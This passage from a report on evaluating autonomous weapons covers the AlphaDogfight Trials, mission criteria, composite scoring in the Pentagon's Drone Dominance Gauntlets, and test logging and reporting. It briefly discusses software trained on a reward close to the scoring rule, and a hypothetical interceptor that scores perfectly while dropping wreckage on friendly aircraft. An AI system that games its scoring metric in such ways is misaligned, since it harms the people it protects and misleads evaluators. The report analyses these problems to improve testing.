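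Removing a drone from the simulation the moment it is hit can also be unrealistic. A real interceptor has to determine from its radar or camera whether its shot succeeded. This can take several seconds, and falling debris may look like a live target. Instant removal gives the interceptor immediate, certain confirmation that it would never get in war. Ideally, the dead drone would immediately stop being able to harm anyone, while the interceptor's software would receive only the evidence its own sensors would have provided. Designers can arrange this in a full simulation, but it is much harder with a real drone, which they cannot make fall when a simulated shot hits.

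### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The AlphaDogfight Trials show how much a firing zone can shape a result. DARPA held them in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether AI software could learn close-range air combat in simulation, before trying such software on real aircraft. It hired the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to run the event, and APL built the simulator and the first opponents and evaluated the entries. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's own account.

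DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They first faced APL's software opponents. These included the imitation cruise missile and a program that chose scripted responses based on the state of the fight, such as slowing suddenly to make a pursuer overshoot. The most advanced opponent had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. APL gave the teams opponents to practise against before the first trial, so good results against them partly reflect that practice.

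| Date | Event | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | First trial | APL's software |
| January 2020 | Second trial | APL's software |
| May 2020 | Extra online round, added because of the pandemic | The other teams |
| 18 August 2020 | Final, day 1 | APL's software |
| 19 August 2020 | Final, day 2 | Every other team, from advantageous, neutral and disadvantageous starts |
| 20 August 2020 | Final, day 3 | Knockout between the top four teams, with 20 fights per match from neutral starts; then the champion against a human pilot |

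The simulated aircraft was an F-15 in the first trial and an F-16 from the second onwards, according to Trevithick (2020) in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the software struggled just to fly the aircraft in the first trial, but by the second was producing what looked to pilots like basic fighter manoeuvres. In the semi-finals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron Systems beat Aurora by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final.

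Heron's program, Falco, then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with replica controls. They fought five times from neutral starts at different altitudes, and Falco won every time. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counts 15 valid uses of the gun by Falco and none by Banger.

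The rules did not let the software learn during the event, but Banger could adapt. In the fifth fight, he took the combat down to the minimum altitude. Heron's earlier programs had gone below that altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, and Heron's lead developer, Ben Bell, thought Banger was trying to exploit this. But Heron had focused on fixing the fault before the final, and the tactic only delayed Banger's defeat.

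### How the gun rule favoured the winner

The simulated F-16s did not fire bullets. The Lockheed Martin team's paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, gives the exact rule. A fighter did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide, which means within one degree of the direction of its nose. If the opponent was *d* feet away, the damage per second was:

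(3000 − *d*) / 2500

This gives 1 unit per second at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and nothing at 3,000 feet. A fighter lost when its health reached zero or when it went below 1,000 feet. A fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

At 1,000 feet the cone reached only about 17 feet to either side, so the rule strongly rewarded precise aim. The Navy commander writing in The War Zone estimates that a pilot has around three seconds to use the gun in a head-on pass. At a constant closing speed, the damage rate averages 0.5 per second across the zone, so perfect aim throughout the pass would do 1.5 units of damage. A fighter that kept its target in the cone only half the time would do about half as much.

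Bell told Aviation Week that this decided many of the fights against Lockheed Martin. Both aircraft pointed at each other and did damage, and Falco gained whenever its opponent's nose strayed outside the cone. He credited a control method that emphasised smoothness and adjusted the aircraft about 10 times a second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times a second.

This would have worked less well with a real gun. Bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing opponent. They also spread out in flight, and an aircraft carries a limited supply. Under the trial's rule, a fighter was certain to do damage if it pointed straight at its opponent. There was no trigger, so Heron did not need to teach Falco when to fire. The published rule also did not make a damaged aircraft fly worse, so a fighter could take hits as long as it did more damage than it received. According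 to Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, Bell said that Falco would go into a head-on pass if it estimated a 51% chance of a kill. Those odds make sense in a tournament, but few air forces would accept them with a crewed aircraft.

Falco also received its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and health. APL designed Banger's display to give him matching information, including distance and closing speed, but he had to read the numbers as he flew, while Falco could use them directly. Exact information was especially valuable because the cone was so narrow. If a sensor had misplaced the opponent by slightly more than one degree, a program that aimed perfectly at the reported position would have done no damage.

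Banger's training was another disadvantage. To avoid collisions, training rules keep fighters at least 500 feet apart and restrict head-on gunshots. Colonel Dan Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager, said that both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Banger thought that following the rules had given him habits the AI could exploit. The Navy commander added that a real head-on gunshot would be unlikely to succeed even if the rules allowed it. The simulator did help Banger in one way, because he could make nine-g turns without feeling the force.

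Lockheed Martin's program, which lost the final, also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. This could be because the rules favoured software in general or because both programs were better dogfighters. Testers could separate these explanations by repeating the fights with a modelled gun and imperfect sensors, whereas more wins under the same rule would fit either one.

The choice of rule matters even more when the software learns, because developers can train it on the rule itself. Lockheed Martin's team used a reward close to the trial's damage formula to train the part of its program that chose between tactics, so that its strategy would fit the scoring. Such training improves any skill the formula counts, including skills that would not help with a real gun.

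The team also found that the same program, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. Over thousands of steps, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the later decimal places.

### What the organisers claimed

The organisers acknowledged many of these limits. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek says the AI consistently beat a human pilot "in this limited environment". Pressman's *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (2020) reports that he also said the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. DeMay and colleagues concede that perfect information was unrealistic.

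DeMay and colleagues wanted to know whether software could learn close air combat at all, whether companies outside the usual defence contractors would contribute, and whether a competition would speed up development. They answer yes to each. The leading programs were flying recognisable manoeuvres after four months, the winner was not a traditional Pentagon supplier, and the shared simulator let the government compare teams throughout. Their case for the event does not depend on whether Falco could win a real dogfight. They think a conventional contract, with one delivery at the end, would probably have achieved less. That is plausible, but they had no such contract to compare with.

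Javorsek also hoped to increase pilots' trust in AI. According to The Daily Beast, he said early in the trials that this was the aim regardless of who won the last fight. He had some success with Banger, who said afterwards that he would lack integrity if he claimed not to trust the AI's fine control of the aircraft.

The trials support the conclusion that in less than a year software learned to fly a simulated F-16 well enough to beat an expert pilot under this gun rule. Some later claims went further than the evidence. *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, a set of slides Javorsek presented in 2021, describes it as "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. The trials did not test this, because no pilot flew with AI assistance and every fight was one against one with guns only.

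## The criteria: what counts as doing well

Even if every ruling on the interceptor's shots is correct, the claim that it stopped the attack in 34 of 40 runs depends on what "stopped" means. If ten drones attack and the interceptor shoots down nine, it has destroyed 90% of the attackers. But if the tenth sets fire to the fuel depot, the base may be out of action for a week.

### Component performance and mission effectiveness

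Testers can measure how well each part of a weapon works, such as how far away its radar can detect a small drone or how often its software identifies one correctly. A measure of effectiveness instead shows whether the weapon achieved its mission. For an interceptor defending an air base, it might be the share of attacks after which the base can launch aircraft within an hour.

Component figures help engineers see why a run failed. They also accumulate quickly, because one run can contain hundreds of detections but has only one outcome. However, they can improve without helping the mission. If a new radar detects drones at 4 kilometres instead of 2, the interceptor gains 50 seconds against drones flying at 40 metres per second. The extra time is little use if the interceptor carries six missiles and the enemy sends ten drones.

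The weapon's contribution to a mission result is harder to determine. The base might survive because guns on the ground shot down four drones, or because the attackers hit an empty hangar. Testers could repeat the scripted attack with the interceptor switched off to see how much difference it made.

### Criteria for an autonomous weapon

Evaluators need to define mission success before the first run, because the same run can fail under "no drone reaches the base" and succeed under "the base can still launch aircraft." It also helps to record the damage, since a yes-or-no result can be the same whether a drone crashes just inside the fence or destroys the control tower.

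Losses exchanged are usually measured as the ratio of enemy losses to one's own. If the defenders destroy 30 drones and lose three interceptors, the ratio is 10 to 1. But if an interceptor costs $60,000 and a drone $5,000, the defenders have lost $180,000 to destroy $150,000 worth of drones. That could still be a good trade if the drones would have hit parked jets, but the ratio doesn't count the damage prevented.

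Evaluators need to count attacks on friendly or protected targets separately. Protected targets are people and things that the law of war forbids attacking, such as civilians, hospitals and soldiers who have surrendered. Evaluators also need to record how many chances the weapon had to make the mistake. If the friendly aircraft came within sensor range in only 15 of the 40 runs, the programme office has only 15 runs of evidence. Enemy drones that the interceptor failed to attack have to be counted too, because a weapon that never fired would never attack a friendly or protected target. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they raise the level of confidence the software requires before attacking, the interceptor will probably attack fewer friendly aircraft but let more drones through.

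Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. The interceptor can break them while attacking an enemy, for instance by shooting down a drone over a town where the commander has banned firing. That run would be both a mission success and a violation. A test of obedience has to include situations where breaking a rule would help the interceptor stop its target. If no drone ever flies over the town, the absence of violations there is not evidence that the interceptor obeys the ban. Some rules depend on judgements, such as whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, so several officers may need to review the recordings and decide separately whether the interceptor broke them.

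A low number of operator interventions may mean that the weapon rarely made mistakes or that the operator missed them. Evaluators therefore have to separate the attacks the operator was right to stop from those the operator should have allowed, and look for bad attacks that nobody stopped. If an operator calls off five attacks and three were on real enemy drones, only two of the five were targeting errors.

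Time to engage is usually the time from first detection to the shot. The slowest engagements matter most, and one in 20 may have taken 40 seconds even when the average is six. Faster is not always better, because an operator who needs four seconds to recognise a friendly aircraft cannot save it if the interceptor fires two seconds after displaying it as a target.

To test whether operators can predict the weapon's behavior, testers can pause a simulated run, ask the operator what the weapon will do next, and compare the answer with what it does. They should also compare the operator's accuracy with that of a simple rule. If the interceptor attacks the nearest drone 80% of the time, someone who always answers "the nearest" will be right 80% of the time without understanding the weapon. The other 20% of cases are a better test of the operator's understanding. However, an enemy can exploit the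 predictable behavior that operators find reassuring.

### Comparison with a human crew

A score of 34 successes out of 40 is hard to judge on its own. One way to judge it is to give a human crew the same job in the same engagements. If the crew stops 28 of the 40 attacks, commanders can see what they would gain by switching to the autonomous system. An error in the assumed kill probability also distorts this comparison less than it distorts the system's score alone, because it affects both results, although not equally if the crew and the system take different shots.

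The result depends heavily on the human crew and its equipment. An expert team at midday sets a higher standard than a tired one at four in the morning. A real crew might phone the control tower to ask whether a friendly aircraft is due, so a test without a phone sets the human standard too low. For the same reason, unequal access to data made Banger's defeat in the AlphaDogfight Trials harder to interpret.

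A human crew and an interceptor with the same average performance can also pose different risks. Human crews vary, so ten crews at ten bases are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same night, but ten interceptors with the same software might all misidentify friendly aircraft in the same fog. A human crew is also a poor standard for tasks it can hardly do. Beating a crew trying to track 50 drones by eye does not show that the interceptor can protect the base.

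Human performance is not automatically acceptable either. If crews attacked a friendly aircraft once in every hundred engagements, an air force would want an autonomous system to do better. The realistic alternative to that system may also be a crew with better software, which neither side of the comparison represents.

### What a single score hides

Buyers often want one number, so evaluators multiply each criterion by a weight and add up the results. Consider two weapons, each with scores out of 100 for mission performance, operator rating and readiness for production:

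| System | Mission | Operator rating | Production | Total with weights 70/20/10 | Total with weights 50/25/25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 72.5 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 80 | 76.5 | 77.5 |

A wins by 3.5 points with the first set of weights and loses by 5 with the second, although neither weapon has changed. If *m*, *o* and *p* are the weights for mission, operator rating and production, A's lead is:

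15*m* − 20*o* − 30*p*

When operator rating and production have equal weights, A wins only if the mission counts for more than 62.5% of the total. An army that needs a few weapons next month might reasonably prefer A, while one that needs 10,000 and has many new recruits might prefer B. Someone has to choose the weights, ideally before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find ones that favour a preferred company.

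A criterion's stated weight can also differ from its actual effect on the ranking. If every competitor scores between 95 and 100 on the mission, those scores can separate them by at most 3.5 points at a 70% weight. Operator ratings that range from 50 to 90 can separate them by 8 points at a 20% weight, so the ratings would probably decide the contest.

A weighted total of scores lets a weapon's strengths make up for any weakness. For example, a weapon that attacks a friendly aircraft could recover the lost points by being cheap to build. Evaluators can prevent this by making some criteria pass or fail and adding up scores only for the weapons that pass. They can also publish the separate scores so that buyers with different needs can apply their own weights.

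### Round one of the Gauntlet

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program uses composite scores to decide large orders. Each of its four rounds includes a trial called a Gauntlet, and the companies with the best scores receive orders. The Pentagon plans to spend $1.1 billion over the four rounds on small drones that explode when they hit their targets. A pilot on the ground usually steers the drone by watching video from its camera. In their prepared Senate testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026) said that the Pentagon intended to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028.

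The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, from mid-February to early March 2026. The programme had invited 25 companies, but the participants named in DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* add up to 26. There were three missions:

- a long-distance strike on stationary targets at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 kilometres
- an urban strike, which could mean flying one room deep into a building
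- an optional strike with a live warhead, flown by the companies' own pilots

Soldiers, Marines and special operations troops flew the first two missions after only two hours of training on each drone. Short training favors drones that are easy to learn, which matters if the Pentagon wants ordinary units to use them, but the results show much less about what a drone could do after a month of practice.

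Reports disagree on how many operators took part. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* and DroneXL (2026) both give roughly 100 personnel. *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, Zoldi's report of a talk by the programme's head, Travis Metz, gives roughly 60 operators, who rotated through about 800 flights. Sixty is probably the better figure for those who flew, since it comes from the account closest to the organisers. The other 40 may have been support or evaluation staff, although Inside Unmanned Systems reports that all 100 received the training.

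The programme ranked 11 companies high enough to receive orders. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* lists their scores out of 100 and the initial order sizes:

| Company | Score | Drones ordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skycutter | 99.3 | Up to 2,500 |
| Neros | 87.5 | 2,400 |
| Napatree | 80.3 | Undecided |
| ModalAI | 77.7 | 2,240 |
| Auterion | 77.0 | 2,160 |
| Ukrainian Defense Drones | 72.9 | 2,000 |
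| Griffon Aerospace | 72.0 | 1,920 |
| Nokturnal AI | 70.3 | 1,840 |
| Halo Aeronautics | 70.2 | Undecided |
| Ascent AeroSystems | 70.1 | 1,600 |
| Farage Precision | 70.0 | Undecided |

Nokturnal AI scored only 0.2 points more than Ascent but received an order for 240 more drones, worth up to $1.2 million at the price limit of $5,000 each. Whether 0.2 points reflected a real difference depends on how much scores varied from flight to flight. Metz acknowledged that the weather and differences between operators affected the results.

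### What the score combined

The total score combined results from the long-distance and urban missions, the operators' ratings and an estimate of production capacity. The live-warhead strike could add bonus points. DroneXL reports that military operators did all the scoring, but Inside Unmanned Systems describes separate evaluators who scored accuracy, setup time and time to find the target. The second account is more convincing, because soldiers with two hours' training were unlikely to be able to estimate a company's production capacity.

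The programme does not seem to have widely publicised its exact weights. DroneXL says the scoring method was on the programme's website, but neither DroneXL nor the other press accounts give percentages. The closest official statement is an early request for information, quoted by DefenseScoop, which said scoring would be "primarily related to achievement of two missions". An unofficial tracker by Midwest Nice Advisory calls mission performance the "primary driver" and says operator ratings and production had "significant weight". Both descriptions fit either set of weights in the example above, so outsiders cannot check whether a modest change in the weights would alter the ranking.

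Skycutter came first in long-distance strike, second in urban strike and third in the operators' ratings, yet it lost only 0.7 points overall. If operator ratings counted for 20% of the score, Skycutter could have lost at most 3.5 points on a 100-point rating scale, unless bonus points offset a larger loss. The three best-rated drones may therefore have had almost identical ratings. Napatree came first with the operators but finished 19 points behind Skycutter, so it probably lost most of those points on missions or production.

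The programme also published separate rankings, which show some trade-offs that are not visible in the total score. GreenSight, for example, came fourth in urban strike but did not make the main leaderboard. According to Midwest Nice Advisory, nine of the 26 drones had perfect urban scores. If that is right, those nine tied on the urban mission whatever its weight, and operator ratings had to separate them.

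After each mission, operators answered questions including "Would you take this drone to battle?" Metz said the answers correlated with every other data point. The soldiers may have been good judges, or those who had just hit the target may have rated everything about the drone more generously. In the second case, adding the ratings to the mission results partly counted the same success twice.

Later deliveries offer a rough check on the production estimates. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by 25 August companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's order tracker. The Pentagon had put the orders at 30,000 in June, and the difference between the two order totals may partly reflect orders the tracker did not yet show. Only three companies had finished their deliveries. Neros, which had scored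 well on production, was the first and won a bonus order for 2,000 more drones. Ascent, which the programme had rated the most production-ready, was not among the three. Roblin blames an industry-wide shortage of parts, so the delays are weak evidence against the estimates.

### Whether round one included jamming

Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) says that Skycutter's drone flew in "deeply contested electromagnetic environments" where radio-controlled rivals lost control. This might explain its score, because the drone was steered through a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long, which radio jammers cannot affect.

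But Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* says the long-distance mission took place "in a non-jamming environment". Inside Unmanned Systems also says that the first round did not test resistance to counter-drone defences. Metz's account probably explains the confusion. Pine trees at Fort Benning weakened the drones' radio signals, but the cable-controlled drones kept working. Radio conditions were therefore difficult, but nobody appears to have jammed the drones on purpose.

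Trees block radio signals mainly when a drone flies low or far away, while an enemy can choose when and on which frequencies to jam. The first-round results therefore show that the cable helped in a forest, but not how well the radio-controlled drones would perform against enemy jamming. The cable also has drawbacks, including its weight, the risk of tangling and the difficulty of circling back for a second attack.

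Accounts also differ on night flying. Zoldi reports urban missions by day and night, while Inside Unmanned Systems says the round did not test night operations. Defense Daily mentions an optional night strike that did not count towards the mission rankings, so some drones may have flown at night without being ranked on it.

### The June qualifier and round two

For the second round, the programme split long-distance and close-quarters attacks into separate contests, so a large drone built to fly 20 kilometres no longer lost points for performing poorly inside a building.

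Gauntlet II also used pass-or-fail criteria, first in a qualifier at Camp Grayling, Michigan, from 8 to 19 June. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* lists 49 companies with 79 types of drone, while Inside Unmanned Systems' earlier *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* lists 48 companies with 78 types. Each company brought 20 drones.

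S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through a Pentagon contracting channel, required long-range drones to fly at least 10 kilometres. Close-quarters drones had to enter a building through a window and reach an adjacent room, amid radio interference similar to that in a city. Every drone needed a wireless control link, and testers would fly cable-controlled drones both with and without the cable. Drones that passed would then face harder tasks to determine their ranking.

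Company pilots flew the qualifier, so its results show what the drones could do with expert pilots rather than newly trained soldiers. Companies that advanced had to deliver 120 drones at least two weeks before the Gauntlet or face disqualification. The delivery gave some evidence of their production capacity, although a winning order is for thousands of drones.

The second Gauntlet followed in August at Fort Carson, Colorado. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports 1,858 flights by 23 types of drone from 19 companies. The plan called for soldiers to train for three or four days instead of two hours. They had to find and hit targets from 15 kilometres away or at close quarters, and repeated part of each run after dark, according to ExecutiveGov. In separate parts of the trial, the drones faced electronic warfare and live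 counter-drone weapons. Inside Unmanned Systems had expected continuous jamming, but the later account suggests it may have been limited to those parts.

| Place | Long-distance strike | Close quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Perennial Autonomy | Neros |
| 2 | Hyperscale | ORQA US |
| 3 | Neros | XTEND Reality |
| 4 | Skycutter | Vector |
| 5 | Swarm Defense Technologies | ModalAI |

Amir (2026) reports in *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO* that Perennial won by a large margin. Comparing this round's scores with the first round's would be misleading, because the missions had changed and the weights may have too.

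Skycutter fell from first to fourth in long-distance strike and missed the close-quarters leaderboard. XTEND, Vector and Swarm Defense, which had all missed the first leaderboard, finished in the top five. After the first round, Inside Unmanned Systems suggested that electronic warfare might strengthen the position of cable-controlled drones. The final rankings do not obviously support this, but they can't settle the question because the drones, the competitors and the amount of training also changed.

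Officials said that all 11 long-range drones reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones had reached 10 kilometres in the first round. This is progress on one part of the mission, since a drone can reach the target area and still miss. The figures may not be directly comparable, because the first counts types of drone, perhaps after several attempts each, and the second could be a share of types or of flights. The 11 drones had also already passed a qualifier that required them to fly 10 kilometres.

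The Pentagon planned to order about 60,000 drones from the winners. According to Military Times, it ordered 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial. Neros got the larger order even though Perennial beat it in long-distance strike, presumably because Neros won places in both contests.

### How much autonomy the Gauntlets tested

Soldiers flew the drones in both rounds, so the Gauntlets mostly tested how well people could use them. Some drones had terminal guidance, which takes over for the last part of the flight. Neros says its version lets the drone fly itself "to an operator-selected target", which makes it semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Zoldi reports that many successful attacks in the first round relied on some form of terminal guidance, so software contributed to the hits but did not choose the targets.

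Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes plans for the second round to favour drones that could recognise targets automatically, search an area on their own or let one operator control several at once. None of these capabilities was compulsory. Perennial later said in its own press release that its drones had delivered "autonomous engagement", but the phrase does not establish whether the drones or their operators selected the targets.

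The published results include no figures for attacks on friendly or protected targets, breaches of rules of engagement, or how well operators could predict what the software would do. A drone could get a perfect mission score in these trials without having to distinguish an enemy truck from an ambulance. The missing figures matter less when a soldier chooses each target than they would for the interceptor.

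The Pentagon plans to include more advanced autonomy and moving targets in later rounds. The request for the third round, issued on 28 September 2026, describes more complex missions, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*. If those missions let software select targets, the programme will need to add vehicles and people that the drones must not attack, and count any attack on them as a failure regardless of other scores.

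## How results are recorded and reported

In run 23 of 40, four drones attack at dusk in light rain while a friendly transport aircraft comes in to land. The interceptor shoots down all four and the transport lands safely. The results sheet records only that the attack was stopped and the friendly aircraft was not engaged. Evaluators need much fuller records to tell whether this result came from the interceptor's ability or from luck.

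### What testers record

| Record | What it contains for run 23 | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions | Where the interceptor, the drones and the transport were, ten times a second | With only one entry a second, a drone flying at 40 metres per second moves 40 metres between entries |
| Shots and rulings | The time and direction of each simulated shot, the kill probability, the random draw and the ruling | Without the draw, nobody can check whether a different kill probability would have changed the ruling |
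| Sensor inputs | The camera images, radar returns and identification signals that reached the software | Compressed images can lose the detail that misled the software |
| Internal state and decisions | How the software labelled each object, with what confidence, and how it ranked its targets | The developer has to build this logging into the software |
| Operator actions | Button presses, orders and radio calls | An empty log does not show whether the operator was watching |
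| Video | The operator's screen and the airfield | Nobody may have time to watch it all |
| Questionnaires | What the operator noticed and expected | Operators who already know the result may remember the run differently |
| Versions | The software, AI model, settings, simulator and terrain map | Staff may forget to note an overnight update |

All these records need a common clock. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the operator pressed "stop" before or after a shot.

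Raw sensor data take up a lot of space. One uncompressed high-definition camera recording 30 colour images a second produces about 56 gigabytes in a five-minute run, or more than two terabytes in 40 runs. Testers can save space more safely by keeping the raw images from whenever any aircraft was within the camera's range. Keeping only those from moments when the software identified a target would lose the evidence on drones it failed to detect.

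Recording which software version was used in each run can change how a score is interpreted. Suppose the developer updated the software after run 20, and the interceptor stopped 15 of the first 20 attacks and 19 of the last 20. The overall score is 85%, but the old version scored 75% and the new one, the only version that would be deployed, scored 95%. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires test plans to identify how AI components have changed between versions and which data are real or synthetic. Test organisations must also track the hardware and software used in any mix of live and simulated forces.

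### Sound decisions and lucky ones

The internal log for run 23 shows how close the interceptor came to attacking the transport:

| Time into the run | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 41 seconds | The transport comes out of low cloud, and the software labels it a hostile drone with 93% confidence |
| 42 seconds | The software ranks the transport second on its target list, behind a drone nearer the base |
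| 44 seconds | The interceptor fires at that drone. The adjudicating computer draws 0.83 against a kill probability of 0.7, so the drone survives |
| 49 seconds | The interceptor fires again and destroys the drone |
| 50 seconds | The transport passes behind a hangar, and the software drops it from the list |

The transport escaped because of the random number the computer drew at 44 seconds, but the outcome log records the escape in the weapon's favor. If the number had been lower, the interceptor would probably have attacked the transport next.

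An outcome log can also make a sound decision look bad. Even if the interceptor picks the right target and aims perfectly, some drones will survive both shots by chance. If one reaches the base, the run counts as a failure, and engineers who see only the outcome may try to fix targeting software that worked.

Evaluators should leave the mission result of run 23 unchanged and count the wrong identification separately. If the logs show a friendly aircraft on the target list in five of the 40 runs, the absence of attacks is much less reassuring. The count depends on how testers define a wrong identification, because the software may mislabel a distant aircraft for a fraction of a second and then harmlessly correct the label. Testers could decide beforehand to count only friendly aircraft that stay on the list for at least a second.

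The operator's records need similar care, because a run without an intervention may still have contained something to stop. Nobody intervened in run 23, but the screen recording shows a hostile symbol over the transport for nine seconds, and in the questionnaire the operator reports noticing nothing unusual. Together, these records point to a problem with the display, the training or the operator's attention.

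### Finding the cause with cognitive instrumentation

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for tools that record a system's perception, reasoning and planning. Engineers build them into the system, and testers turn the data into displays that might highlight where the software was uncertain. According to the guidebook, these tools can separate coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data, and sensor or hardware problems. In run 23, each would leave different traces:

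- With a sensor problem, the raw image of the transport is already bad, perhaps because there is water on the lens.
- With insufficient training data, the image is clear but the label is wrong, and the software also mislabels other pictures of transports at dusk.
- With an inadequate algorithm, the software receives the transport's friendly identification signal, but its method for combining evidence gives the camera too much weight.
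- With a coding error, the method is right on paper, but the program discards the signal because a programmer confused seconds with milliseconds.

Adding more pictures of transports would not fix a program that discards identification signals, but it might stop the error from recurring in the same scenario. The fault would then stay hidden until an unfamiliar aircraft arrived.

The guidebook also recommends changing the conditions to see how the system responds. Testers could replay the recorded inputs from run 23 through the software with one of them altered, for example by removing the rain from the images. They could also run a patched version of the software on the original recording, but the recording is valid only until the patched version acts differently. If the patched interceptor turns left where the old one turned right, the camera images no longer match its position, and testers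 need a simulation or a new flight.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that the tools are expensive to build, add complexity, and can produce more data than testers can handle. The tools may also fail to explain an AI component's decisions. A log can show that a neural network gave the transport a 93% chance of being a drone, but testers cannot tell why from the millions of numbers behind that figure. The department suggests adding tools designed to explain AI decisions, and says that cognitive instrumentation currently lacks resources.

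Logging can also slow the software, as the guidebook warns that runtime monitors can. If the developer removes the logging before fielding the weapon, it may react faster in combat than it did in the test. Leaving the logging in would be better, and would also help investigators after a real engagement.

### When a run becomes a "no test"

A "no test" is a run that officials throw out because a fault in the test, rather than in the weapon, prevented a valid result. A target drone might crash on take-off, a position recorder might fail, or an unrelated aircraft might stray onto the range. An overheated interceptor radar or an operator's mistake is not a good reason to throw out a run, because the radar and the operators are part of the system under test.

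It is sometimes hard to decide whether a run should count. If the interceptor loses its data link because of interference from the range's own transmitter, the panel has a reason to exclude the run, since the interference was not planned. But an enemy could jam the link in the same way. The panel could exclude the run from the success rate for unjammed conditions and still report the loss of the link as a weakness.

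The US Army holds scoring conferences to classify the failures it finds in reliability testing. The members usually come from the programme office, the future users and the evaluator, whose interests differ. A programme office that needs a good result has a reason to blame failures on testers or on misuse by soldiers. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) says such pressures affect which test events officials exclude and even the rules for scoring a failure.

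A reasonable panel for the interceptor would include the test director, an experienced operator from outside the trial and the independent evaluator, who would have the final say. The developer's engineers could explain the logs but would not vote. The panel should write its rules before the first run and, where possible, judge each run without knowing the result.

Striking out four of the interceptor's six failures raises its score from 85% to 94%, just as leaving out safety halts would. The higher figure may be right if faults on the range spoiled those four runs, but it is suspicious that the panel struck out no successes. If range faults hit four of the 40 runs at random, the chance that all four would be failures is about 1 in 6,100. The faults may have caused the weapon to fail in those runs, or nobody may have looked for faults in the runs that went well. The panel should therefore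 check every run, including the successes, against the same list.

Excluding failed runs inflates a weapon's score even if testers repeat those runs. Suppose a weapon succeeds 85% of the time and testers repeat every failure once, counting only the second result. The expected score is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.85, or about 98%, even though the weapon has not improved.

A "no test" ruling should not remove everything that happened in the run from the record. If a position recorder fails, testers may be unable to tell whether the interceptor stopped the attack. But if the software also ordered a shot at the transport, that order still counts as an attack on a friendly aircraft.

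### What a usable report contains

The National Research Council explains that the director of the Pentagon test office must by law give an opinion on whether a major programme's testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Because the director judges adequacy separately, he or she can conclude that a weapon with a good score has not been tested well enough.

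Readers need enough detail to check such conclusions. For the interceptor, a usable report would contain:

- the exact versions of the weapon and simulator, and the operators' training
- the number of runs planned, held and excluded, the reason for each exclusion, and the success rate with and without the excluded runs
- the conditions in each run and the opposing force's instructions
- the adjudication method and the assumed kill probabilities
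- separate results for each criterion, including wrong identifications that did not lead to an attack
- every failure, with its cause if known
- unexpected behaviour, including in successful runs
- the limitations of the test, such as conditions the range could not provide

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends recording the steps needed to reproduce each failure and regularly reviewing past failures for patterns. If six failures all happened in fog, for example, they may share a cause and need only one repair rather than six.

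Reports should include unexpected behaviour even when the weapon completes its mission. Suppose an interceptor waits until drones are over the base before firing, because its shots are more accurate at short range. It may get a perfect mission score while dropping wreckage on parked aircraft. The Department of Defense's manual requires test teams to document unexpected behaviour and emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which arises from how the system's parts interact. It also calls for short documents called model cards, which set out an AI model's intended uses, measured performance and limitations, and data cards, which explain where the model's data came from and how people prepared them.

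These duties have a large gap because the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until the procedures for testing it mature. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight program learned this way, and an interceptor could learn its tactics the same way. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing of such an interceptor, but the manual's more detailed instructions on documentation would not cover it.

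### Who owns the data and who can see them

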